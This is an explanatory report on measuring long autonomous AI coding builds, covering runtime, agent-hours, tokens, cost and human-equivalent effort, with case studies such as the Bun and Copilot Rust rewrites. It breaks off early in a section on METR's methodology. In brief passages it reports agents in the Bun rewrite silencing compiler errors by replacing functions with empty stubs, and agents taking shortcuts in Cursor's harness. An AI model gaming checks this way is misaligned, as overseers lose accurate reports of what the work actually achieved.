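# Measuring long autonomous software builds: runtime, agent-hours, tokens and human-equivalent effort

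## The measures and the arithmetic that connects them

A long autonomous software build is a programming project that AI agents carry out over many hours, days or weeks with little human help. Companies usually announce such a build with one figure, which may be the hours the agents ran, the tokens they used (the units of text that a model reads and writes), or the months a human team would have needed to do the same work. These figures measure different things, and no fixed rate converts one into another.

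### What a build consists of

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A coding agent's tools let it read and edit files, run commands and start tests. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the text so far and calls a tool, the tool's result is added to the text, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On average, a single request led to about nine model calls and eleven tool calls.

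A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context window, the working memory where everything the agent reads or writes accumulates. The window has a fixed limit. When it fills up, the surrounding software can summarise the older text and continue the session, or start a new session and pass on notes. A build that lasts for days usually consists of many sessions, some running in sequence and some in parallel.

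That surrounding software is the harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes its core as a loop that calls the model and routes the model's tool calls to the machines that execute them. For a long build, the harness also assigns work, restarts agents and runs tests. An engineer at Anthropic built a harness with three agents for multi-hour projects. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator wrote the program one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults back. The planner turned a one-sentence request for a tool to make retro video games into a specification with 16 features.

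A multi-day build differs from ordinary use of a coding agent mostly in that the next instruction comes from the harness rather than a person. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a current model, describes engineering runs of several days in which a lead agent coordinates hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand.

### Why people want one number

Anyone who pays for agents, or wants to know whether this year's are better than last year's, needs a way to measure the size of a finished project. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* makes the commercial case for using human engineering hours. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, rejects counts of raw activity because a mechanical clean-up can touch thousands of lines in an afternoon, while a two-line fix can take hours of investigation. Some valuable tasks, such as reviewing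 code, produce no code at all. Companies already pay for engineering by time, so a manager can convert hours into money.

This argument for the unit is sensible, but it comes from a vendor, and a large number of human hours helps sell its product. The argument also applies only to hours of human work. Headlines use "hours" for the elapsed time while agents run as well, which is a different measure.

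### Runtime and agent-hours

Wall-clock runtime is the time elapsed between the start and end of a build, however many agents were running. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* measures short tasks in the same way, with an execution time that covers the agent's whole run and not only the model's response delay. Much of runtime's appeal is that anyone can calculate it from two timestamps.

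Elapsed time also includes idle time, however. SyFI TraceLab, the website where the TraceLab group publishes newer figures from its logs, reports that the average coding session lasted 7.5 hours from first event to last. For 6.8 of those hours, the agent was waiting for its user. The model generated text for about 14 minutes, and tools ran for 23. A few sessions that people left open for days raise this average (the median session lasted 4.3 minutes), but when the group caps every pause at one hour, waiting for the human still takes up 64% of the time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of production traffic, covers 35,037 coding sessions from one day, which also spent far more time idle than executing.

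A person took part in all of those sessions. An unattended build lacks the long human pauses, but its agents can still wait for one another, for a restart or for a usage limit to reset.

Agent-hours are the running times of all agents added together, so ten agents active for one hour make ten agent-hours. OpenAI divides the total by eight to get agent-workdays, which it compares with human labour. An agent-workday matches a human workday only in length, because it measures eight hours of running time regardless of what the agents produced.

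The count depends on what "active" covers. A workable rule counts an agent as active while its model generates text or a tool runs on its behalf, and as idle while it waits for a person, another agent or a restart. Some billing systems make a similar distinction. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a charge of $0.08 per session-hour for agents the company hosts, which does not accrue while an agent waits for a message or for permission to use a tool.

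### Tokens and their cost

A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Providers bill for three main types. Output tokens are those the model writes, including its reasoning. Input tokens are those it reads, such as instructions, files and command results. Cached input is text the provider has kept from an earlier call and charges less for when the model reads it again.

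Most tokens in agent work are cached input because the whole session history goes back to the model at every step. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median step involved about 119,000 cached tokens, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Across all the logs, 52.6 billion of the 54.9 billion input tokens came from the cache, while output totaled 187 million. So when a developer announces that a build took billions of tokens, nearly all of them may come from rereading the same text.

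Cost depends heavily on the mix of input, output and cached tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A billion tokens therefore cost $200 if all are read from the cache and $40,000 if all are output. In the proportions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a billion would cost about $670, excluding the surcharge for writing to the cache. The cost of the same work can also change between model versions, since the same tokens cost a quarter more with the previous version, Fable 5.1.

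The token count for a given task also varies. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier research in which token use could differ by a factor of 30 between two identical runs of one prompt. In its own experiments on tasks from the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, replacing a full specification with a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%.

The best evidence against using tokens as a measure of output, even on average, comes from ordinary engineering work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared five weeks of token use by 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, with the code changes (commits) they recorded. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use consumed between 39 and 240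 times as many tokens as those at the 10th.

Some of that gap arises because commit counts don't capture code quality or work that changes no code. JetBrains staff reported also using agents for analysis, research and planning. The study covers people directing agents, and the link might be tighter in an unattended build. But the results don't support treating a token total as a measure of how much software was produced, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend using token spend for resource accounting at most.

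### Human-equivalent effort

Runtime, agent-hours, tokens and dollars measure the inputs to a build. Human-equivalent effort describes its output as the working time that a stated kind of human would need to produce the same result without AI. Large amounts usually appear in person-months or person-years, where a person-year is the work of one person for one year. Ten people can complete ten person-years of work in one calendar year, so human-equivalent effort does not measure calendar time.

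Human-equivalent effort depends heavily on the kind of human specified. An engineer who wrote half the codebase and a contractor who first saw it this morning would need very different amounts of time, as would one engineer working alone and a team that has to hold meetings.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, formally defines human-equivalent expenditure in a review of capability metrics. Let s_A(x) and s_H(x) be the scores that an agent and a human reach on a task after an expenditure x, in money, tokens or time. An agent with budget b scores s_A(b), and the human-equivalent expenditure is what a human would need to reach the same score, s_H⁻¹(s_A(b)).

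This requires a score for the product and some knowledge of how humans progress on the same task. A "48 hours" headline provides neither, only a value of b. METR describes two simple comparisons that work. One is to fix the budget and compare scores, and the other is to fix the score and compare budgets, in which case the smaller budget is better. METR adds that the budget should include all resources used, such as those for experiments an agent runs, and not only the model's own computation.

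METR's 50% time horizon is also given in hours, but it measures the difficulty of tasks. It is the time humans take to complete tasks at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it does not measure how long the model runs.

### The accounting identity

The following line of bookkeeping connects inputs to output:

human-equivalent effort = wall-clock hours × number of agents × share of time active × share of work that survives in the product × human hours replaced per productive agent-hour

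Multiplying the first three factors gives agent-hours. The fourth factor removes the hours spent on work that another agent overwrote or a later version replaced. This leaves productive agent-hours, which the fifth factor converts into human hours.

In an invented example, two teams each run ten agents for 48 hours, and both teams' agents are active 70% of the time. The teams differ only in how much of their work lasts and how much human labour each hour of it replaces.

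| | First build | Second build |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock hours | 48 | 48 |
| Agents | 10 | 10 |
| Share of time active | 70% | 70% |
| Agent-hours | 336 | 336 |
| Share of work that survives | 40% | 10% |
| Human hours replaced per productive agent-hour | 3 | 1 |
| Human-equivalent effort | about 403 hours | about 34 hours |

The first build would take a person about ten 40-hour weeks, and the second less than one week. Yet both teams can truthfully report that their agents built software autonomously for 48 hours, or for 42 agent-workdays. Agent-workdays sound more like a measure of labour, but neither figure shows the difference between the builds.

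The identity is true by definition because its last factor is human-equivalent effort divided by productive agent-hours, so no observation could contradict it. It can therefore produce an estimate only if the last factor is obtained independently, for example by timing people on comparable tasks. If a developer simply assumes that each agent-hour replaces three human hours, the resulting estimate reflects that assumption and is not a finding.

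Some factors are also harder to determine than others. Timestamps give the first two, and logs can give the third. The fourth requires comparing the finished product with everything the agents did, and the fifth requires evidence about humans. Errors multiply, so a developer who overstates each of the last two factors twofold overstates the result fourfold.

A fair objection to the fourth factor is that an abandoned attempt may have taught the agents which approach to avoid, so the hours spent on it had some use even though none of the code survived. The identity can account for this by raising the last factor, because the surviving hours then count for more. Human engineers discard attempts too, and those hours belong in the human total. A developer should not credit the dead ends twice, once as surviving work and again through a generous conversion rate.

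### Why more agents do not shorten a build in proportion

Doubling the number of agents does not halve the hours, because the other factors in the identity also change.

Some work has to happen in order. Agents cannot test a program before it exists, or write code against an interface that nobody has settled. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the consequence for parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction f of a job is serial and n workers share the rest perfectly, then

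speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

With 20% serial work and 16 agents, the speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/16) = 1 / 0.25 = 4. If one agent would need 100 hours, the 20 serial hours remain, the other 80 shrink to 5, and the build takes 25 hours. With 64 agents it takes 21.25 hours, and no number of agents brings it below 20.

In the same example, sixteen agents are available for a combined 400 hours over the 25-hour run, but the job takes only 100 hours of work, so they are active 25% of the time. Reporting the number of agents times the runtime as agent-hours would therefore overstate the labour fourfold.

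Amdahl's formula leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of one to five agents, each team with twenty small programming subtasks and a varying number of dependencies between them. The median speedup was 1.36 when the subtasks were assigned in advance. It was 0.88 when the agents divided the work among themselves, so a typical self-organised team was slower than one agent alone. These teams edited the same files at the same time, rewrote each other's work and started subtasks before the pieces they depended on were ready. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments.

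Using teams of agents increased token use much more than speed. On the most serial tasks, with fixed assignments, teams used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, with a speedup of 1.13. Mieczkowski and colleagues also counted idle rounds, in which agents exchanged messages and used tokens but finished nothing. Under the ordinary rule, those agents were active, so their time would count toward agent-hours.

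These exercises were short, used at most five agents, and ran on models that stronger ones have since replaced, so the exact speedups are weak evidence for what would happen in a week-long build with hundreds of agents. Communication overhead should still grow with the number of agents, because five agents have 10 possible pairs and sixteen have 120.

The same software can have quite different runtimes depending on how the harness divides the work. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) treats a project as a network of files that depend on one another, and scores a division of the work as W + αC, where lower is better. W is the length of the longest chain of work that must happen in order, C is the amount of context that agents have to pass to each other, and α sets how much C counts relative to W. Splitting the project more finely shortens the chain but adds handovers.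 On 18 projects drawn from open-source libraries, a simple system that assigned files in parallel ran 1.56 times as fast as a sequential agent and cost 60% more. The paper's own system, which keeps closely connected files with one agent, ran 2.10 times as fast and cost 35% less. These times exclude testing, which can take much of the time in a real build.

The serial part may also be human work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sets f to the share of a task that needs fresh human judgment and derives the same ceiling, because agents can take over the routine work but decisions must still wait for a person. This result comes from a model and simulations, not measurements. The paper also gives the standard reply to Amdahl, which the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988, that people who get more processors often tackle a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. With agents,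 this would mean a larger product in the same 48 hours, with no change in runtime.

### What makes a run long

Many hours of runtime could be removed without changing the product, which suggests that those hours don't reflect achievement.

Slow inference, the generation of text by the model, is the clearest example of something that can lengthen a run without changing the code it produces. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A whole run speeds up by less than that because tools also take time. SyFI TraceLab finds that within a request, from the user's message to the final answer, text generation takes 38% of the time and tools take 61%. Making only the generation 2.5 times as fast would shorten such a request by about 23%. A 48-hour run with the same mix would then take about 37 hours and could produce identical code.

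A few slow operations account for most tool time. In the earlier logs of Zhu and colleagues, calls lasting more than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but 85% of tool time. Typical slow operations include compiling a large program and running its full test suite. A faster machine would run the same tests in less time, reducing the runtime without making the product worse.

Repeated failures also lengthen a run. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average. METR includes a cost measure based on this, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If each attempt at a component takes three hours, an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time needs 12 hours on average, while one that succeeds three quarters of the time needs four, so the weaker agent produces the longer run. Benchmark evidence fits this. *How Do AI Agents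 Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that higher token use does not lead to higher success rates. Agarwal and colleagues, reviewing several such studies, note that failed attempts cost more than successful ones and that the extra tokens go into rereading files, retrying, and continuing after a solution already passes.

A better model may therefore have a shorter runtime for the same result. The first invented build produced work worth 403 human hours in 48 hours of runtime. Suppose a new model doubles both the share of work that survives, to 80%, and the human hours replaced per productive agent-hour, to six. Ten agents, still active 70% of the time, would then produce the same work in 12 hours, but judged by the headline runtime, the new model would seem to have done a quarter as much.

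Harnesses change in the same direction. The Anthropic engineer who built the three-agent system had earlier needed to clear the context and restart the agent at intervals because the older model began to wrap up its work too soon. These restarts added tokens and delay. With Claude Opus 4.5, they were no longer needed. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the division into short work cycles and had the evaluator check the work once at the end instead of after every cycle.

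In practice, an opposing effect often hides this one. Anthropic notes in its study of agent autonomy that more capable models and parallel subagents shorten the time an agent works before stopping, while more ambitious tasks lengthen it. A rising runtime could therefore come from harder projects or from slower progress on easy ones.

A long run is not always padding. Agents lose track of lengthy tasks as their context fills, so one that still makes useful changes on the third day can do something that many earlier systems could not. Extra time and money can also produce a better product. The harness run that produced the engineer's video-game tool cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent's run with the same prompt. When the engineer played both versions, the characters in the single agent's version appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The game in the harness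 version was playable, though a character could overlap with a platform and a wall blocked the way through one level.

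## What developers report about single builds

Most public figures on long autonomous builds come from the companies whose models or tools did the work. Each account describes a single build, so it can show that such a build is possible and, if it is detailed enough, how it was done. We can't calculate a success rate from these accounts because nobody knows how many other builds went unreported.

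### The hour counts of late 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In its announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company said it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". The announcement does not name the tasks or give the number of runs, agents or tokens. It also does not define "maintaining focus", which could mean anything from finishing a hard project to still doing relevant work on the second day.

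Fortune (2025) reported that the model had built an entire application over 30 hours with minimal oversight, and that Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier, could work autonomously for only seven hours. Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarises an article in The Verge, reports that the application was a workplace chat program of about 11,000 lines and that the model stopped when it had completed the task. Stopping on completion makes the claim stronger, because a run can also last 30 hours if nobody ends it sooner.

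Little of the 30 hours went into writing the final code. If a line takes ten tokens and the model generates 50 tokens per second, it could write all 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes. The other 29 hours must have gone into reasoning, testing, waiting and code that was later deleted or replaced, in unknown proportions. Because runtime includes all of these, the rise from seven hours to 30 doesn't mean that the newer model achieved four times as much.

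In November 2025, OpenAI reported in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* that it had seen this coding model "work on tasks for more than 24 hours" in internal evaluations. OpenAI says the model keeps revising its work, fixes failing tests and delivers a successful result, but gives no success rate. The technology news site The Decoder noted that OpenAI shared no details of the workloads. The announcement includes a trimmed and sped-up video of the model reorganising the code of one of OpenAI's own tools.

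OpenAI explained that such a run gets past the context window limit through "compaction", in which the model condenses its own history and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. A 24-hour run may therefore be one session to the user while the model works from a series of condensed records. The launch also introduced a setting that makes the model reason for longer to produce better answers, so users partly choose the runtime.

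Both announcements report the longest runs observed, with no average beside them. Neither figure is a time horizon in METR's sense.

### Cursor's browser and code migration

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, described two much larger builds. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents worked for close to a week on a web browser written from scratch and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Hundreds of agents ran at the same time. In the second build, agents replaced one user-interface framework with another in Cursor's own codebase. The replacement took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. It passed automated tests but still needed careful review.

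The migration therefore ran about three times as long as the browser build but added about a quarter as many lines, so ranking the two builds by runtime gives the opposite order from ranking them by lines of code. The lower line count doesn't make the migration the smaller achievement, because changing a product that people already use imposes constraints that writing a new program doesn't.

"Hundreds" is too vague to give a useful count of agent-hours. Two hundred agents running for a full week would make 33,600 agent-hours, and nine hundred would make 151,200. Even with an exact number of agents, multiplying by hours would give only an upper limit on the work done. In an early version of the harness, agents had to lock a shared file before claiming a task, and Lin writes that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. For those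 twenty agents, the multiplication would have overstated the work about eightfold.

The most quoted figure from the post, "trillions of tokens", appears twice. The introduction mentions hundreds of agents on a single project, over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens. Near the end, Lin says that Cursor used trillions of tokens across these agents "toward a single goal". Neither sentence names the project. The million lines match the browser, so the token figure most naturally refers to it, but the post also covers the migration, a faster video renderer and several builds that were still running. It gives no separate token count for any project.

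The introduction also describes the agents as writing these tokens. If two trillion were output, the agents would have written about two million tokens for each line of the browser. Most of the tokens were probably cached input, as in ordinary agent sessions. Cursor doesn't give a cost, and nobody can calculate one from the total without knowing the split between input and output.

### A C compiler in two weeks

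In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

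If all 16 agents ran without a break, the build took

16 agents × 14 days × 24 hours = 5,376 agent-hours

or 672 agent-workdays. This is a ceiling, because any pause lowers it. Dividing by 2,000 sessions gives an average of at most about 2.7 hours per session.

"Two weeks" therefore says little about how long one agent can keep working. Carlini's harness was a short script that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent had to work out the state of the project from notes, progress files and the code itself. The prompt told the agent to keep going until the result was perfect, but Carlini remarks that it had no choice, because the loop runs forever. (One agent did end its own loop by accident, with a command that killed the program running it.)

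The continuity came from the stored code, the notes and the tests. A few sessions may have been much longer than the average. Picking up an unfinished project every few hours and improving it takes skill, but a different skill from holding one line of thought for 14 days, and a reader who sees only "two weeks" can't tell which one occurred.

The agents produced 1,400 output tokens for each line of the finished compiler. At ten tokens per line, the final code would account for less than 1% of the output. The rest includes reasoning, commands, notes, messages and code that later versions replaced. At 50 tokens per second, generating all the output would take about 780 agent-hours, or 14% of the ceiling. The remaining time would go to running tools, waiting and idle machines.

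The 2 billion input tokens probably exclude cached text, because they amount to only about 14 input tokens for each output token. In the developer logs of Zhu and colleagues, the ratio was about 12 to 1 without cached input and nearly 300 to 1 with it. If the compiler agents reread their history at a roughly typical rate, a total that included cached tokens would be many times larger. Two developers could therefore report very different token counts for the same build if only one of them counted cached tokens.

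At one stage, agent-hours also stopped tracking progress. Early on, hundreds of independent tests were failing, and each agent could take a different one. Compiling the kernel, however, was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Agent-hours accumulated 16 times as fast as with one agent, with no gain in progress. The researcher solved this with a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only some files with the compiler being built, so that each agent had a different fault to find.

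Carlini kept contributing after the build had begun. He says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and that he designed new tests as he saw what the agents got wrong. When new features kept breaking old ones near the end, he added stricter automatic checks. He also added a quick option that runs 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent left alone would spend hours running tests without making progress. He doesn't say in the write-up how many hours he worked. His only comment on human-equivalent effort is that the build cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to produce the compiler himself.

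A build's duration alone conveys little about its size or how much a person steered it. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used coding agents to port part of the Ladybird browser's JavaScript engine to the programming language Rust. That port also took about two weeks, but it came to 25,000 lines, and the developer steered it with hundreds of small prompts. He thought the work would have taken him multiple months by hand.

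### Two rewrites with an engineer in charge

Two larger projects from 2026 translated existing programs into Rust. A named engineer led each project and published an estimate of the human effort the work would otherwise have taken.

The first program, Bun, runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that Anthropic had bought Bun and employs him. About 64 agents ran at the peak. Before the merge, they used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached tokens and 690 million output tokens, which would cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

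This is the most complete token report of any case here, and it shows how quickly a dollar figure goes out of date. At current Fable 5.2 prices, the same tokens would cost about $89,000, excluding the surcharge for writing to the cache. If the announcement had given only the total of 79 billion tokens, 92% of that figure would have been cached text.

Running 64 agents for 11 days would take at most 16,896 agent-hours. The post describes 64 agents as running for all 11 days in one sentence and as the peak in another, and the hourly commit log fits the second description better. Agents made about 3,800 of the 6,502 commits on May 6 alone, and fewer than 60 on May 10. Commits are a poor measure of activity, but it is unlikely that the same number of agents were equally busy on both days. Some hours were also lost because Sumner had forgotten to raise the speed limit on the server's disk, so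 one slow search could freeze it for minutes.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents spent about two of the 11 days translating the code, none of which worked when the translation ended. They then spent about 12 hours on compiler errors. Most of the 11 days went into making the program run, pass its tests on six platforms and meet the team's standards for a merge.

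The log also allows a rough estimate of how much of the work survived, which most reports omit. The hourly entries total about 1.8 million new lines, and the final change added 1,009,272, which suggests that about 57% of what the agents committed lasted until the merge. The true share could be higher because the log counts moved and reformatted code as new, and lines are only a proxy for hours.

The accounting identity can be used with these figures to check whether the claimed equivalent is plausible. Three person-years are about 6,000 hours, at 2,000 hours per year. If the agents were active half of the time and 57% of their work survived, each productive agent-hour would have replaced about 1.2 human hours. That rate isn't absurd, but it depends on Sumner's estimate and an invented share of active time, so it adds no evidence that three person-years is right.

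The build also needed human supervision. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and for most of the 11 days he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, agents began to undo each other's changes, so he had them stop using the commands responsible. Later, agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so he gave the reviewing agents a rule against workarounds. In his summary, he credits one engineer who was "closely monitoring" the agents.

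The second rewrite moved the software that runs GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and was merged in 128 separate changes. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that it used around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time.

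GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) calls the headline true in a narrow sense, but teammates built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the code, so the three weeks don't cover all the human labour.

The human equivalent is harder to interpret than Bun's. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the project would have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". This gives the calendar time but not the team size, so the amount of work is unclear. It would be 5 to 10 person-years for a team of five, or 12 to 24 for a team of twelve.

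The Bun and Copilot projects both translated a working program into Rust, produced between 800,000 and a million lines, and had token costs of the same order. Yet the Copilot rewrite took about nine times as long, an extra 13 weeks. Much of the difference probably comes from how the teams chose to release the code rather than from differences between the agents. Sumner replaced everything at once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time in the live product, shipping 135 releases along the way, according to Engineer's Codex. The slower schedule let the rest of GitHub's team keep working.

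### The cases side by side

A dash in this table marks a missing figure.

| Build | Runtime | Agents | Tokens | Cost | Lines of code | Human involvement | Claimed human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, chat program | 30 hours | — | — | — | about 11,000 | "minimal oversight" | — |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, internal tasks | more than 24 hours | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Cursor, browser | close to a week | hundreds | "trillions", perhaps with other projects | — | over 1 million | — | — |
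| Cursor, migration | over three weeks | — | — | — | 266,000 added, 193,000 removed | review still to come | — |
| C compiler | two weeks | 16 | 2 billion input, 140 million output | just under $20,000 | 100,000 | one researcher built tests and harness, hours unknown | — |
| Bun | 11 days | about 64 at peak | 5.9 billion uncached input, 72 billion cached, 690 million output | about $165,000 at list prices | about 1 million added | one engineer, monitoring on most days | three engineers for about a year |
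| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks | 15 parallel sessions for one component | — | about $120,000 | over 800,000 | about three weeks of the lead engineer's time, plus teammates | a team for a year or two |

Runtime is the only column with an entry in every row. The last column has entries only for the two rewrites, and both are estimates by the engineer who led the work.

The entries under "agents" count different things. For the compiler and Bun, they are the number of agents running at once. leerob reports in *Building low-level software with only coding agents* that building an image compressor took 520 agents over five days, counting each conversation as one agent. Counted that way, the compiler took nearly 2,000 agents, and Bun would have taken far more than 64. Bun's workflow used four agents for each translation task: one to write, two to review and one to apply corrections. If each of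 the 1,448 files had its own four, the translation stage alone would have used 5,792 agents.

Line counts have a similar problem, because several different counts could pass as the size of one project. The Bun post gives 535,496 lines for the Zig original without comments, about 780,000 for the Rust code at the time of writing, and just over a million for the merged change. Human labour also varies greatly for a given number of lines. OpenAI describes an internal product that reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing the agents. That is up to 15 person-months for a codebase about as long as Cursor's browser.

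Token costs per line were similar, at about 20 cents for the compiler, 16 cents for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. These figures shouldn't be treated as a going rate, because the models, prices and ways of counting lines all differed, and Bun's figure falls to 9 cents at current prices. The compiler used about twice as many output tokens per line as Bun. That may be because the Bun agents had a finished program to translate, but two builds are too few to establish the reason.

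If Bun's agents ran for the maximum of 16,896 agent-hours, they used about 4.7 million tokens per agent-hour, including cached text. At that rate, 500 agents would use about 390 billion tokens in a week, well short of the two trillion or more implied by Cursor's "trillions". Either Cursor's total includes work other than the browser, or its agents used tokens several times as fast. Bun's agents were idle for part of the time, so their rate per active hour was higher than 4.7 million, and this comparison can't show which explanation is right.

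### The case for reporting runtime

Despite all this, runtime is still some evidence of what an agent can do. An agent that works for a day without help and ends with a working product must have kept to its goal and recovered from its mistakes, since any sizeable project will produce failing tests and wrong turns. Earlier agents typically solved part of a large problem and then stopped to wait for a person.

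A long successful run can be stronger evidence of a low error rate than a short one. Suppose that in every hour an unattended agent has a fixed chance of making a mistake that ruins the project. It would complete a 30-hour run about 4% of the time if that chance were 10%, and about 74% of the time if it were 1%. One successful 30-hour run, picked in advance, would therefore favour the lower error rate by about 17 to 1. A successful one-hour run would hardly distinguish between the two rates, because the agent would succeed 90% of the time at the higher rate and 99% at the lower.

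The argument is strongest when the product is checked against tests that someone else wrote. Bun's suite of more than a million checks predated the rewrite, and Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most established compiler test suites. Passing tests is still a limited standard, and Carlini warns that people easily see tests pass and assume the job is done when it rarely is.

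Runtime is also more informative when models are compared on the same task. Carlini had used the compiler project to test earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Lin found that in Cursor's harness, Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 stayed focused for longer. Neither Carlini nor Lin quantifies these differences, but their reports suggest that endurance is a real property of models and has improved. For the compiler, the useful result was which programs each model's compiler could build, and the two-week runtime adds little to that.

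### Why the success stories prove less than they seem to

The 17-to-1 figure above applies only to a run picked in advance, but developers choose which runs to publish after they know the outcome. If the chance of ruin is 10% per hour, a developer who makes 100 attempts at a 30-hour project has about a 99% chance of at least one success. If the hourly chance of ruin is 1%, at least one success is practically certain. The announcement would read the same in both cases, so readers could no longer use it to tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one.

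Nobody outside these companies knows how many attempts there were. Selection among repeated attempts probably matters more for the 24-hour and 30-hour records, because a project on the scale of Bun is too expensive to repeat 100 times. With large builds, a company can instead try many different projects and write up the ones that went well. Lin mentions several builds that were still running when the post appeared, so its readers can't know how they ended.

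The longer accounts do report failures. Cursor abandoned two ways of coordinating agents, the Bun server crashed several times when its disk filled up, and the compiler agents never managed to build one component needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. But these projects succeeded overall, and estimating a failure rate would also require reports of projects that produced nothing usable.

The developers also have an interest in the outcome. Sumner and Carlini work for the company that sells the model they used. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and used GitHub's product to do the rewrite. Their figures may well be accurate, and the Bun account in particular includes details that show its author's mistakes. Their interest affects which projects become public more than whether the numbers are true.

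No company gave the same specification to a team without agents and recorded its hours, so the human equivalents are personal estimates. Sumner says the Bun team would never have spent a year on the rewrite, and would realistically have stayed with Zig and kept fixing bugs. The estimate of three engineers working for a year may be a fair measure of the size of the work, but the company didn't save that much labour.

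Restarts also weaken the case for using runtime as a measure. The simple model treated a serious mistake as the end of the project. In a build with many sessions, the harness can discard a failing agent and start a new one from the last version that passed the tests, so the project can continue for weeks even if few individual agents would last a day. Cursor's harness started afresh after every cycle, and Lin says that agents still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift. This hardly matters to a buyer who wants finished software, but for anyone trying to learn how long one agent can work reliably, the length of the unbroken sessions matters much more than the total runtime. An upper limit on the average session length can be calculated from the compiler figures, but not from Cursor's "close to a week".

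## Experiments that time humans on the same tasks

Unlike the companies behind the large builds, METR times paid professionals on a set of tasks. It gives the same tasks to AI agents and summarises the comparison as a 50% time horizon. For short tasks, the horizon is based on measured human hours, while the human equivalents for Bun and Copilot are estimates. But METR's tasks are far smaller than the builds, and only 31 of the 228 in its January 2026 suite take a person eight hours or more.

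### How METR calculates the horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses the time humans take as a measure of a task's difficulty because agents often seem to have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If that is right, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for agents.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR hires people with an average of about five years of relevant experience. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible.

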